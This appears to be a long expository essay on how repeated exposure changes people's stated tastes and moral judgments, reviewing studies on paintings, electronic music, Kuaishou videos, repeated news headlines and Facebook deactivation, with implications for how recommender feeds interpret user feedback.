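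Cutting's slides don't settle whether exposure works through familiarity alone or by helping people notice a painting's merits either. He argued that if students were judging quality, a few showings in class shouldn't have changed their choices. That counts against the idea that people see quality at a glance, but not against the idea that they need several looks. Cutting also assumed that many lesser-known works are as good as the famous ones. If they are, and if exposure helps people notice, students' choices should move towards an even split, and 48% is close to one. The best argument for familiarity alone is that each showing lasted two seconds, without comment, which is very little time to discover a painting's merits.

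How people look at a picture may affect their liking for it as much as how often they see it. In experiments with portraits, people who repeatedly evaluated the pictures came to prefer the more challenging ones, while people who only saw them repeatedly did not. This suggests that some liking comes from the effort of engaging with a picture, which is closer to reflection than to scrolling. It also means that asking people to evaluate something several times may change what they like, even if the questions are neutral.

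One possible test of whether people have learned to appreciate a painter is to show them many of the painter's landscapes and then ask about others they haven't seen. Someone who has learned to appreciate Alfred Sisley should also enjoy unfamiliar Sisleys, and Cutting called such an experiment a good idea. But he also cites an experiment by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in which people repeatedly shown particular Chinese characters or polygons came to like them and, to a lesser degree, others of the same sort that they had never seen. Familiarity alone could therefore explain a liking for unfamiliar Sisleys. Researchers would also have to check whether exposure made people better at telling Sisley's stronger paintings from his weaker ones, or from imitations.

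The difference between the two explanations matters for a feed because it affects how far a platform can trust the answer. The woman on the train has more reason to like football clips than she did in June if she has learned to notice good passing, but not if the clips have only become easy to watch. She would tap "yes" in both cases, so the platform can't tell from her answer which is true.

### An hour of electronic music

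Recommender systems mostly show people new items of a familiar kind, and neither classroom experiment set out to test this kind of exposure. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) came closer in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who listened to a lot of music but not very often to electronic music. Participants received recommendations only in the middle four weeks of the 12-week study. On each weekday of that period, they listened to a three-minute mix of excerpts from four tracks, for a total of one hour of music over 20 sessions.

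Half the participants heard a different genre of electronic music in each session, while the other half heard only trance, a high-energy dance style. The researchers assigned people randomly, using a method that balanced the two groups on familiarity with electronic music and initial attitudes. They analysed the answers of 94 people after dropping those who had missed too much of the study.

Participants filled in a questionnaire at the start, after each week of listening, and at the end of the twelfth week, six times in all. For the explicit measure, they said whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, every two weeks, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each "yes" counted one point, for a score from 0 to 5. For the implicit measure, they did a timed task in which they sorted pleasant words, unpleasant words and the names of genres such as techno and dubstep.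 If someone sorts faster when the genres share a key with the pleasant words, the researchers infer a positive association that the person may not be aware of.

Openness rose slightly over the four weeks of listening. The median score stayed at 4, but later scores were higher than earlier ones in about 54% of comparisons. Four weeks after the sessions ended, the figure was 52%, which is compatible with no change since the start. Porcaro and colleagues infer that exposure makes people more open and that the effect fades quickly once the exposure ends.

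The drop from 54% to 52% is too small to show decay. In the twelfth week, the share of people scoring 3 or more was still above its starting level, by about 12 percentage points in the varied group and 6 in the trance group. These results fit a small rise that lasted about as well as one that faded.

On the implicit measure, the median moved from slightly positive to almost neutral and was still there at the end. Porcaro and colleagues suggest that listening helped people let go of both good and bad associations. Some of this is probably noise, because people's scores at the start and after four weeks of listening correlated at only 0.30. On a measure that unstable, people who begin at either extreme tend to score nearer the middle next time. Such noise wouldn't lower the group's median, but that drop was small, about 0.06 compared with a standard deviation of 0.42 at the start.

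The bigger difficulty is that everyone heard electronic music, so the study had no unexposed group. Comparing the two groups tests the effect of variety, and the researchers found no difference between them on either measure. To measure the effect of exposure, they had to compare each participant's earlier and later answers, which can't separate the effect of the music from other causes of change. Participants answered the same questions six times, were paid, and may have wanted to please the researchers. The study also ran from May to July, when people may be more in the mood for dance music anyway.

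Participants also heard electronic music outside the experiment. The researchers could track everyday listening on 66 accounts, which averaged 56 electronic tracks each over the 12 weeks. At three minutes a track, that is almost three hours, compared with one hour from the study. Half the participants also began with an openness score of 4 or 5, so many had little room to move up.

At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the sessions, only about half did, while the trance group's answers hardly changed. People who heard more variety had also come to see electronic music as more varied by the end. So when someone in that group says yes to an hour of electronic music, she may have a different kind of music in mind than she did two months earlier, even if her taste is the same.

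The groups also differed in how often they opened a playlist of the full tracks, which was available after the sessions. The median was 15 openings per session in the varied group and 9 in the trance group. The trance group tended to rate its music higher, though this difference was less certain. A service that ranked by ratings might therefore recommend more trance to these listeners, while one that ranked by clicks might recommend more variety.

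When asked at the end of the study to look back, participants rated their openness on a five-point scale as 2.94 before the study, 3.43 during it and 3.48 afterwards. They remembered a clear and lasting rise, but the questionnaires they had filled in along the way showed only a small and uncertain one.

The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the changes isn't directly comparable. Still, most people who later placed their earlier selves near the middle of the scale had sounded keener at the time, with about three in four saying they would be open to an hour of electronic music every week. They may have understated their earlier openness because they expected the study to have changed them. A preference formed on reflection depends partly on how a person thinks her tastes have changed, and she may be wrong about that.

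### Similar videos on Kuaishou

An hour of music spread over four weeks is little exposure compared with what a short-video app provides. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, examined data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, to see what happens when users watch many similar videos. They collected 34.2 million views by 7,176 users during one week in August 2020. These users averaged nearly 700 views each per day, so they were heavy users.

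Gao and colleagues inferred users' satisfaction from the share of a video they watched and the time they spent in its comments, rather than by asking them. Each video had one to four of 31 category tags. The researchers grouped the views by how many videos with the same tag the person had watched within an hour, and by how long it had been since the last one. Average satisfaction fell as people watched more similar videos and as the gaps between them shortened.

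Boredom is a natural explanation for this pattern, but people who skip a lot could produce it without getting bored. Gao and colleagues consider their hypothesis proved, noting that even the smallest group in the first comparison contained more than 31,000 views. A sample that large makes the averages precise, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

Suppose every video lasts 30 seconds and one in ten is about football. In an hour, someone who watches each video to the end sees 120, including 12 about football. Someone who watches six seconds of each sees 600, including 60 about football. The second person sees five times as many football clips, closer together, and watches only 20% of each, but she watches the last one for as long as the first. To separate boredom from a habit of skipping, the researchers would need to follow the same person through a session and allow for her usual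 pace or, better, vary the mix of videos at random.

Their recommender uses a model in which repeated exposure can only do harm:

satisfaction = interest / (1 + *e*).

Here *e* is the combined effect of the earlier videos in the session. A video counts for more if it was recent and similar to the current one, and some people can tire sooner than others. When *e* is 0.5, satisfaction is two-thirds of the person's interest, and when *e* is 2, it is one-third. Interest stays fixed no matter how many videos the person watches. The model can therefore represent boredom but not the growth in liking that Zajonc described.

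Boredom and growing liking can easily occur in the same person because they work over different periods. After thirty football clips on a Tuesday evening, the woman on the train may skip the next one, yet by September she may like football more than she did in June. What she says she wants will therefore depend on when the app asks. If it asks straight after the thirtieth clip, her answer will mostly reflect boredom, and the app may cut football for weeks because of a mood that would have passed overnight. If it waits until morning, the boredom will have gone, but any liking that comes from familiarity will remain.

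People may notice that they are bored and allow for it when asked what they want to see. The effect of familiarity is harder to notice. Cutting's first group of students seem to have favoured pictures they had seen before, though they recognised hardly any of them.

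## Moral judgments of news stories seen many times

Repetition can also change the beliefs and standards people judge by. Suppose the woman on the train sees the same story ten times, about a flight attendant who slapped a crying baby. The app then asks whether she wants more stories like it, or whether the account that posted it belongs in her feed. Her answer will depend partly on how bad she thinks the slap was and whether she believes it happened, and the repetition may have changed both.

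Seeing the story repeatedly may make it seem notorious, so that she condemns the slap more. Or the story may upset her less each time, which psychologists call emotional desensitisation, so that she condemns the slap less. In most experiments so far, people have judged a wrongdoing a little less harshly after reading about it several times. Researchers call this the moral repetition effect.

### Two weeks of text messages

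The early experiments took place in a single sitting, with only minutes between readings. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect also occurs in daily life by texting headlines to American adults for 15 days. Participants received five headlines a day, two hours apart. They replied to each with a rating from 1 to 6 for how interesting it was, and earned five cents per reply. On the sixteenth day, 607 of them completed a survey.

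The survey contained 16 false headlines about corporate wrongdoing, with the company names taken out. Eight were new to the participant and eight had appeared in the texts. Each person saw two of the repeated headlines twice, two four times, two eight times and two 16 times, counting the survey itself. The researchers rotated the headlines, so a story that one person saw 16 times was new to others. Participants rated each one from 0 to 100 on how unethical the behaviour was, how angry it made them, how unusual it seemed and how true they thought the headline was.

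On average, people rated the new wrongdoings 80.85 for unethicality and the repeated ones 79.40. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap was 1.43 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1. The standardised effect, *dz*, which is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person, was 0.12. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55% of people judged the repeated wrongdoings more leniently than the new ones, and the rest judged them more harshly.

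A second model relates the rating to the number of views:

unethicality = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(views).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is 0 for one view and 2.77 for 16. Someone who has seen a headline 16 times should rate the behaviour 0.80 × 2.77, or about 2.2 points, lower than someone seeing it for the first time. Each doubling of views lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, so the second view lowers it as much as the ninth to sixteenth combined. The researchers fitted a curve of the same shape to the truth ratings, with a slope of +1.49.

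| Times seen | Predicted unethicality | Predicted truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 49.0 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 79.2 | 51.0 |
| 16 | 78.6 | 52.1 |

For unethicality, this curve fitted better than a straight line or a single drop with no further change. An earlier experiment found no further drop between the second and sixth views, but the curve predicts a fall of only 0.9 points there, which is easy to miss.

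The slope may overstate the effect of repetition. Headlines with 16 views arrived every day, so people had received them the day before the survey. Some headlines with four views arrived on days 4, 8 and 12, which left four days for any anger to recover. On average, people had therefore received the most repeated headlines more recently, and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of recency.

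Participants' guesses about the study's purpose are a less likely explanation. When asked what the researchers were testing, only three of the 607 participants mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment, and another 14 mentioned desensitisation or changes in feeling. The survey also warned participants that they might have seen some of the headlines before, but this warning did not cancel the effect of repetition.

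Pillai and colleagues suspect that even a small effect could matter across millions of social media users, though adding people doesn't make the average shift larger. A change of one or two points would alter yes-or-no answers only among people who were already nearly undecided, and few people are unsure whether slapping a baby is wrong.

### Less anger and more belief

Lower anger statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the shift. Repeated headlines made people 2.08 points less angry than new ones, and each one-point drop in anger went with a 0.47-point drop in ratings of how unethical the behaviour was. Multiplying the two gives roughly one point. People also found the repeated wrongdoings 1.54 points less unusual, which accounts for another quarter of a point. They may have taken the stories' familiarity as a sign that the behaviour was common, and common behaviour tends to seem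 more acceptable.

This breakdown relies on correlations between people's answers in the same survey. Someone who had already decided that an act wasn't so bad may have reported less anger as a result. The researchers randomised which headlines people saw repeatedly, but couldn't randomise how angry people felt about them.

People were also more inclined to believe headlines they had seen before, even though all the headlines were false. The average truth rating was 47.33 for new headlines and 51.12 for repeated ones. This is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after encountering it before. The usual explanation is processing fluency, as with the mere-exposure effect, but here people take the ease of processing as a sign of truth.

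Pillai and colleagues suggest that people condemn a wrong less when they believe it happened, because those who want to think the world is fair work harder to excuse a wrong that seems real. One might expect the opposite, since a real slap is worse than one in a novel. The evidence for their explanation is thin. The path through perceived truth accounts for only 0.08 points, and truth ratings had no reliable link with unethicality after the researchers controlled for anger and unusualness. A simpler reading is that belief hardly mattered, because people can judge how wrong it is to slap a baby without deciding whether anyone did.

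### Telling people to use reason

In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) ran seven experiments with 3,301 people and found that participants judged business misconduct, everyday wrongs and the sharing of fake news more leniently if they had read the descriptions before. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their moral judgments on reason rather than emotion, which supports the idea that repetition softens judgment by dulling anger.

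This result is the best support in this line of work for the hope that reflection can undo a feed's influence. But the effect is usually only two or three points to begin with, so its disappearance means only that any remaining effect was too small to detect.

The answer from an earlier experiment is less clear. Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, studied how people judge the spreading of a false story, rather than the behaviour it describes. They used 12 fake-news headlines about American politics that had circulated. Participants saw six of them four times each, rating them on things like how funny they were. They then read a notice saying fact-checkers had confirmed that none of the events had happened, and said how unethical it would be to publish each of the 12 headlines.

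In the first experiment, 138 people rated publishing a familiar headline as about four points less unethical than publishing a new one. They rated the familiar and new headlines about equally accurate (1.45 versus 1.43 on a four-point scale). Repetition can therefore soften moral judgments even when a clear warning keeps it from changing beliefs.

The third experiment tested the effect of reflection. Just before the ratings, the researchers randomly assigned 761 people to two groups. They told one group to think very hard and ignore gut feelings, and required them to type two reasons about the ethics of publishing each headline before rating it. They told the other group to answer quickly, on first instinct, and pay attention to their feelings.

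| Instruction | New headlines | Seen four times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on instinct | 68.23 | 65.38 | −2.85 |
| Deliberate and give reasons | 71.56 | 70.11 | −1.45 |

Deliberation seems to have halved the effect, but the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the data are compatible with deliberation leaving the effect unchanged or removing it completely. When the researchers left out headlines that participants had mistaken for true, as they had planned in advance, the difference was larger and statistically significant. Deliberation did not clearly weaken the effect of repetition on whether people would share a headline or block someone who posted it.

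The experiment also had no group without instructions, so a difference between the groups could mean that deliberation weakened the effect or that telling people to use instinct strengthened it. The second looks less likely, because the effect was about as large in the instinct group as in the first experiment, where people had no such instructions.

Effron's instruction may have worked better because it was specifically about emotion. People who type two reasons for an opinion can still rely on their feelings, even if the instructions tell them not to. Participants in the two projects also judged different things, and anger may matter more in judging a cruel act than in judging the publication of a silly headline.

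Deliberation also raised the ratings overall. People who had to give reasons judged even the new headlines 3.3 points more harshly, which is more than repetition lowered the ratings in either group. Someone who reflects may therefore reach a different answer from the one she would have given before the repetition.

What people deliberate about matters too. Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026), in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, found that people were less willing to share fake news after deliberating about the ethics of doing so. In one of their experiments, with 311 people, moral deliberation lowered sharing intentions compared with both a different deliberation task and no deliberation, while the other task made no detectable difference. They didn't vary how often people had seen the headlines, so the experiment can't show whether moral reasons protect against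 the effects of repetition. It does show that a designer who chooses what people reflect on also influences their answers.

### What reasoning leaves in place

People reason from what they already believe. The woman on the train may set her anger aside and ask whether the slap really happened, whether cabin crew often behave like this and whether the airline could have prevented it. If repetition has made the story seem truer and the behaviour more common, those beliefs will shape her conclusion even when she thinks carefully. She can follow an instruction to use reason rather than emotion without realising that she needs to check them.

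This is an inference that the experiments did not test, but it is consistent with the finding that the reason instruction eliminated the effect. In the text-message study, the path through unusualness accounted for only a quarter of a point. If reasoning removed all the influence of anger and left that path unchanged, an experiment would almost certainly report no effect, since even the text-message study, with 607 people, could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 points or more. A direct test would have to ask people who had followed the reason instruction how true and how common they thought the behaviour was, and compare their answers for new and repeated stories.

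The effect also depends on what people are asked. Whether they believed a story was true had little bearing on how unethical they found a slap, but it should matter much more when they judge whether a story is worth sharing or an account is reliable. Users of a feed are more likely to be asked for those judgments.

The fourth experiment by Effron and Raj suggests how much beliefs can contribute. The 296 participants rated how unethical it would be to share each headline, this time without any warning that it was fake. They rated sharing headlines they had seen four times as 4.6 points less unethical than sharing new ones. The repeated headlines also seemed more accurate (28.89 out of 100, compared with 24.06), more likeable and more widely seen. When the researchers adjusted for all three, the difference fell to 2.0 points. They emphasise that an effect remained, but more than half of the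 original difference overlapped with changes in belief and liking. The adjustment can't show which of these changes came first.

Repetition also affected which headlines people chose to share. At the end, participants had to choose four of the 12 headlines to pass on to people in a later study. On average, they chose 2.25 familiar headlines and 1.75 new ones.

Thinking about whether a claim is true when first seeing it can reduce the effect of repetition on people's beliefs. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had 172 people rate 16 headlines, half of them true, for either interest or truthfulness. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the accuracy of those headlines and 16 new ones on a four-point scale. People who had first rated interest gave familiar headlines accuracy ratings about 0.15 points higher than new ones. Among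 those who had first rated truthfulness, the gap was less than 0.05. This difference between the groups could have been due to chance, but a second experiment with about 400 people produced the same pattern.

In the text-message study, people rated every headline for interest, the task that left them open to the illusory truth effect here. Scrolling through a feed is probably closer to judging interest than to judging truth. By the time an app asks someone to reflect on what she wants to see, she may have seen a claim a dozen times without considering whether it was true. Even thinking about truth at the start helped only when people knew enough to recognise a false statement, according to earlier research that Calvillo and Smelter describe. Few passengers could check a story about an unnamed airline.

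A person's beliefs about a repeated story can move in different directions. In three experiments, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that repetition can also make people more likely to think that a statement is used as fake news on social media, whether it is true or false. Because the story is familiar, the woman might therefore say that it is probably true if the app asks about truth, and that it is the sort of thing people spread as fake news if the app asks about that.

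### Other wrongs and other sources

Effron worked on most of the research on moral repetition, so independent tests are valuable. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, ran one as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed their plan before they collected data. They also found that repetition reduces moral condemnation of fake news. An online atlas of replications lists the result as a successful replication of Effron and Raj.

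The effect also extends to much milder wrongs. *True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) tested flattering stereotypes such as "women are nurturing". Participants saw 20 of them for two seconds each, then rated those and 20 new ones. One group of 90 rated how true the stereotypes were. Another 90 first read about the harm such generalisations do, then rated how wrong it would be to apply each one to a new person. Repeated stereotypes seemed both truer and less wrong to apply. Different people gave the two kinds of rating, so neither rating could have influenced the other.

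All these experiments repeated the same words. On social media, a person often hears of one scandal from several outlets or friends, which could make it seem more notorious as well as more familiar. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, proposed that repetition reduces condemnation by dulling the emotional response, but that hearing from several sources increases it by suggesting that many people are outraged.

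*Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* reports five experiments, two of them in its supplement, in which 3,939 people read about corporate wrongdoings from three sources. In one of the supplementary experiments, 1,003 people in Britain saw headlines about each wrongdoing from different news outlets. In the other, 807 people saw the same headline shared by different social media users. The table compares the results with those of the earlier studies, all on scales from 0 to 100.

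| What people judged | Earlier exposure | New | Seen before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing fake news | Once | 77.13 | 75.74 | −1.39 |
| Publishing fake news | Four times | 70.44 | 66.37 | −4.07 |
| Applying a flattering stereotype | Once, for two seconds | 44.20 | 42.10 | −2.10 |
| Corporate wrongdoing | 1 to 15 texts over 15 days | 80.85 | 79.40 | −1.45 |
| Corporate wrongdoing | Twice, from different outlets | 70.52 | 68.65 | −1.87 |
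| Corporate wrongdoing | Twice, from different users | 75.67 | 72.58 | −3.09 |

Repetition reduced condemnation even when the sources varied, so desensitisation seems to have been the stronger process. According to the supplement, multiple sources did weaken the effect, because the average across these experiments was smaller than the 3.11 points in comparable earlier experiments with no named source. The evidence for this is mixed. The effect with different users was 3.09 points, almost the same as with no source. The earlier experiments also told people in advance that the news was fake, and the newer ones did not.

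In the experiment with different users, 97% of participants noticed that some headlines had come up before, but, as with the texts, repetition still affected their ratings. The researchers had expected a smaller effect among people who imagined that their ratings would appear on social media. The effect was, if anything, larger in that group, at 3.9 points compared with 2.3 for people who expected their answers to stay private, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

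Another of the experiments emphasized the notoriety of each repeated wrongdoing by presenting it with a count of more than a million negative reactions. Repetition no longer reduced condemnation, though it still dulled people's emotional responses. Brady and Effron conclude that the effects of notoriety and duller emotion on condemnation cancelled out. People may also have simply inferred from the display what answer others would expect, much as film ratings shift towards a displayed score.

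In either case, a platform that compared only the moral ratings would conclude that repetition had changed nothing. The woman on the train could give the slap the same score in September as in June, even though she had become less angry about it and more aware of everyone else's anger.

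## What people said about Facebook after four weeks without it

The experiments so far gave people more of something, such as slides, trance music or headlines, but researchers can also take exposure away. If years of using a feed have raised the value people put on it, some time off should lower that value. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this by paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks around the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked participants to put a price on Facebook before and after the break.

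### Putting a price on Facebook

The researchers measured willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. People can easily exaggerate when nothing depends on their answer, so the researchers used a procedure that rewards honesty. A computer picks a hidden offer, and the participant names the lowest payment she would accept for four weeks without Facebook. If the offer is higher than her price, she receives the full offer and has to deactivate her account. If it is lower, she gets nothing and keeps using Facebook.

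Suppose four weeks of Facebook are worth $60 to her. Her best answer is then $60. If she says $90 and the offer is $80, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she says $40 and the offer is $50, she has to give up Facebook for less than it is worth to her.

The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements for a study of "internet browsing". Of the 2,743 who received an offer, 61% had named a price below $102 to leave Facebook. A computer chose the offers at random, and nearly all were either $102 or nothing, so chance decided who in this 61% left. The treatment group was the 580 people offered $102, and the control group was the 1,081 offered nothing. The comparison leaves out the people who valued Facebook most, because they had named higher prices.

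Participants gave three prices in all.

| When they answered | Period they priced | What the treatment group knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October, before seeing the offer | Weeks 1 to 4 | Nothing about the offer |
| 11 October, after seeing the offer | Weeks 5 to 8 | They would get $102 to leave for weeks 1 to 4 |
| 8 November | Weeks 5 to 8 | What four weeks without Facebook were like |

To keep the last two answers honest, the researchers told people that either one might count, with equal chances.

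### How much the price fell

The second and third prices are for the same four weeks, so the researchers compared the two groups' changes between October and November, as in the football example. The treatment group's average price fell, and the control group's rose. Weeks 5 to 8 included Thanksgiving, and some people wrote that they were less willing to be off Facebook over the holiday. Without a control group, the holiday's effect would have hidden part of the treatment group's drop.

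The treatment group lowered its price by $14.36 relative to the control group, with a margin of error of about $5. To limit the influence of a few huge answers, the researchers counted every price above $170 as $170. When they raised that cap to $1,000, the fall was $18.22, with a margin of about $15. The treatment group's average price in October was $103 with the lower cap and $135 with the higher one, so the fall was about 14% either way.

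This figure includes only the change that people had not foreseen. When the treatment group gave their second price, they already knew they would spend four weeks away from Facebook. Anyone who expected to lose the habit could have already lowered their price for the month after that. The total effect of exposure on how people valued Facebook may therefore be larger, but the trial can't measure the part they expected.

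A shorter break may not have the same effect. In an earlier experiment, students who stayed off Facebook for a week put a higher value on it afterwards, although the change was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. After a week, people may miss Facebook because they haven't yet got used to being without it.

### The $102 offer as an anchor

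Everyone in the treatment group had been willing to give up Facebook for the first four weeks for less than $102. Once they had seen the offer, they wanted an average of $103 to give it up for the next four. The control group's price did not jump in this way.

Some of the jump may reflect a real difference, since the treatment group was now pricing a second month in a row without Facebook. Some participants wrote that eight weeks away would require much more extensive arrangements to keep in touch with friends and co-workers. But other comments suggested that the $102 offer had shifted people's prices towards it, much as a displayed score shifts film ratings. Allcott and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the jump. The procedure gave people a good reason to report their price honestly, but that doesn't help much if they are unsure what their price is.

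The anchor could also distort the estimated fall of 14%. If it raised the treatment group's price as much in November as in October, it cancels out. If its effect had weakened by November, the group's price would have fallen even without the break, and the break had a smaller effect than the estimate suggests. The control group may have been anchored too, by an offer of $0. If that effect wore off, the control group's price would have risen, which would also make the estimated fall too large.

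Legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that a different anchor may have worked in the opposite direction. In November, people may have started from the price they had given earlier and adjusted it downwards. People who adjust from an earlier answer often don't move far enough, so the true fall may be larger than 14%. The trial doesn't show which anchor was stronger.

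The researchers chose $102 because a pilot study had suggested that many people would name exactly $100, and they wanted an offer just high enough to include those people. That many identical answers suggest that people were picking a round number that sounded fair, and someone who does that can easily pick a different number a month later.

### What people did and said afterwards

About three and a half weeks after the break ended, the treatment group reported using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group, which averaged 53 minutes a day. Most of these figures were people's own estimates. Among iPhone users who copied the time from their phone's settings, the reduction was 8% and was not statistically significant. The margin of error was roughly 14 percentage points, so the phone records are compatible with anything from a cut of about a fifth to a slight increase.

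The self-reported drop closely matched what people had planned. At the end of the break, the treatment group intended to cut their use by 21 percentage points more than the control group did. They may have kept to the plan, or remembered it when estimating their use. The account records show that at least some people changed their behaviour. One week after the break, 11% of the treatment group's accounts were still inactive, compared with 3% of the control group's. After nine weeks, the figures were 5% and 2.5%.

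About 80% of the treatment group said that deactivating Facebook for four weeks had been good for them. On average they were also slightly happier and less anxious and depressed than the control group. However, the control group had spent 24 hours off Facebook and rated that day almost as highly. On a scale from −5 (very good for them) to +5 (very bad), the treatment group averaged −2.3 and the control group −1.9. Some of the approval therefore probably comes from a general belief that breaks from Facebook are healthy.

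The break also gave people more reasons to appreciate Facebook. The treatment group was more likely to say that it helps people follow the news and that people would miss Facebook. When asked to write about Facebook's effects, they wrote more about both the good and the bad. The researchers combined these answers and several others into an index of opinions, which did not change detectably because the opposing shifts cancelled out.

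Participants could have produced some of these results by giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 35% of each group believed the study was meant to show that Facebook is bad for people. Their results were much the same as everyone else's, which makes this explanation less likely.

People who said a month off was good for them still wanted a substantial payment for another. Sunstein suggests that their mood may have improved too little for them to remember, or that they cared about things other than mood, such as political news and contact with family. One participant had taken up the piano again during the break, while another had felt cut off from friends. Someone who had both experiences could easily have said the break was good for them and still asked a high price to repeat it.

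### Habit, learning or a wrong forecast

Economists have several explanations for why a month off would lower the price. One is that Facebook is a habit, and the less someone has used it recently, the less she wants to use it now. In that case, her taste has changed. Another is that she learned something about life without Facebook. She may have expected to be bored or lonely and found that she was fine, in which case her beliefs have changed but her taste may be the same.

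She may also have mispredicted her own taste. People tend to assume they will want tomorrow what they want today, which economists call projection bias. In October she feels the urge to check Facebook every hour, so she sets a price for a month of resisting that urge. By November the urge has faded, and another month looks easier than she expected.

In the standard economic model of habit, people foresee how their tastes will change, so they would have allowed for the change in October and had no reason to revise their price in November. Since the treatment group did revise theirs, Allcott and colleagues conclude that foreseen habit can't be the whole explanation and that learning or projection bias probably played a part. But the fading of the $102 anchor could also have lowered the price, so this conclusion is no more certain than the 14% estimate.

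Researchers could tell learning from a faded habit by letting both groups use Facebook normally for several months and then asking them for a price again. If the groups' prices still differed, that would suggest learning, because a habit should have returned by then. In the trial, the treatment group gave its November price while still off Facebook, so that price can't show whether people had learned something or just lost the habit. The gap in inactive accounts shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.5 over the following weeks, which looks like a returning habit, though people who had learned that they were happier without Facebook might also have gone back because their friends were there.

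The explanations give different reasons to trust the later answer. If people learned something, they had better information when they set their November price. If they merely got out of the habit, the November price reflects the taste of someone who hasn't used Facebook lately, and it isn't obvious why that taste should count for more. Allcott and colleagues say it is unclear whether the earlier or the later price is the better guide to people's welfare. A company that surveyed only its regular users would get only the earlier kind of answer.

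### One dollar to use it, $59 to give it up

In April 2018, Sunstein surveyed about 440 Facebook users online. He asked some of them the most they would pay per month to use Facebook, and the median answer was $1. He asked the others how much someone would have to pay them per month to stop using it, and the median was $59.

This is a framing effect, a change in an answer caused by how the same thing is described. In the first question, a month of Facebook is something to buy, and in the second it is something the person already has. People commonly ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Here the median was 59 times as high. In a larger, nationally representative survey that assigned the questions at random, the medians were $5 to buy the month and $98.50 to give it up.

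Sunstein offers several explanations for the gap. Nearly half the people in the first survey said they would pay nothing, and some may have been protesting a charge for something that had always been free. Being asked to pay also makes people think about what else they could buy, while being offered money may not. Some people may use Facebook often but regard it as a waste of time. If protest is the main reason, past exposure influences even this answer, because years of free use have led people to think Facebook should be free.

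The high answers may be no more reliable than the low ones. No money was at stake, and in the larger survey the median price users asked to stop using each of nine platforms was between $88 and $100 ($88 for YouTube, $99 for LinkedIn). People probably don't get nearly the same value from all nine, so many may have just named a sum that sounded reasonable.

In the first survey, the average answers to the two questions were $7.38 and $74.99, a difference of about $68. In the deactivation trial, four weeks without Facebook lowered the average price by $14 to $18. Rewording the question seems to have changed the average about four times as much as deactivation did, though the comparison is rough because the participants and procedures were different.

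An answer can also depend on what people assume everyone else will do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked US college students to price four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave on their own, but would pay an average of $24 for all the participating students at their university to leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6.

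Framing alone can't account for this reversal, because the questions describe different situations. A student who leaves alone misses what her friends are posting, but if they all leave, there is less to miss. When the researchers asked similar questions about map apps, people still wanted money for everyone to give them up, so the method doesn't automatically turn a positive value negative. A student answering an in-app question about whether she wants to see more TikTok videos will probably assume her friends are staying, so her "yes" won't reveal that she would rather they all left.

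### Nine years without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses this experiment to compare how much users with and without ads value Facebook. If ads are a nuisance, users who don't see them should value it more.

In spring 2022, the researchers asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would leave Facebook for a month in return for a sum between $5 and $100, and told them that a random sample would receive real offers. They estimated that half the users would refuse at $31.95 among people without ads and at $31.04 among people with them. The 91-cent difference has a margin of error of a little over $2, so it may be due to chance.

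Ads may bother people very little, or useful ads may make up for annoying ones. The posts that replace ads may be no more interesting than the ads. People may also have habituated, with those who see ads no longer noticing them and those who don't now treating an ad-free feed as normal.

If people gradually get used to ads, the gap between the groups should be largest among newer users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the sample into thirds by how long people had been on Facebook and found no significant gap in any third. This is weak evidence against habituation because the median user had joined more than 11 years earlier. If people get used to ads within a few weeks, even those in the newest third would have done so long before the survey.

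The time people spent on Facebook is more informative. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time there than users without them. This counts against complete habituation, because people who no longer noticed ads might be expected to use Facebook just as much. But ads also send people to other websites, which would reduce their time on Facebook even if the ads didn't bother them.

The survey also doesn't rule out a cost in line with the lost time. A 9.4% reduction in a value of $31.95 would be about $3.00, which is just inside the margin of error. A small cost, or none, could therefore explain the results without habituation, but the results don't rule habituation out. Facebook could test for it directly by turning ads on for some of the people who have never had them and asking for their price after a day, a month and a year. If habituation explains the small difference, their price should fall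 at first and then recover.

Four of the study's seven authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which earns most of its money from ads, and a fifth had worked there during the research. People who hate ads may also have left Facebook before the survey, which would make the results understate how much ads bother users. The researchers found little sign of this, since people in the group with ads had been on Facebook slightly longer on average.

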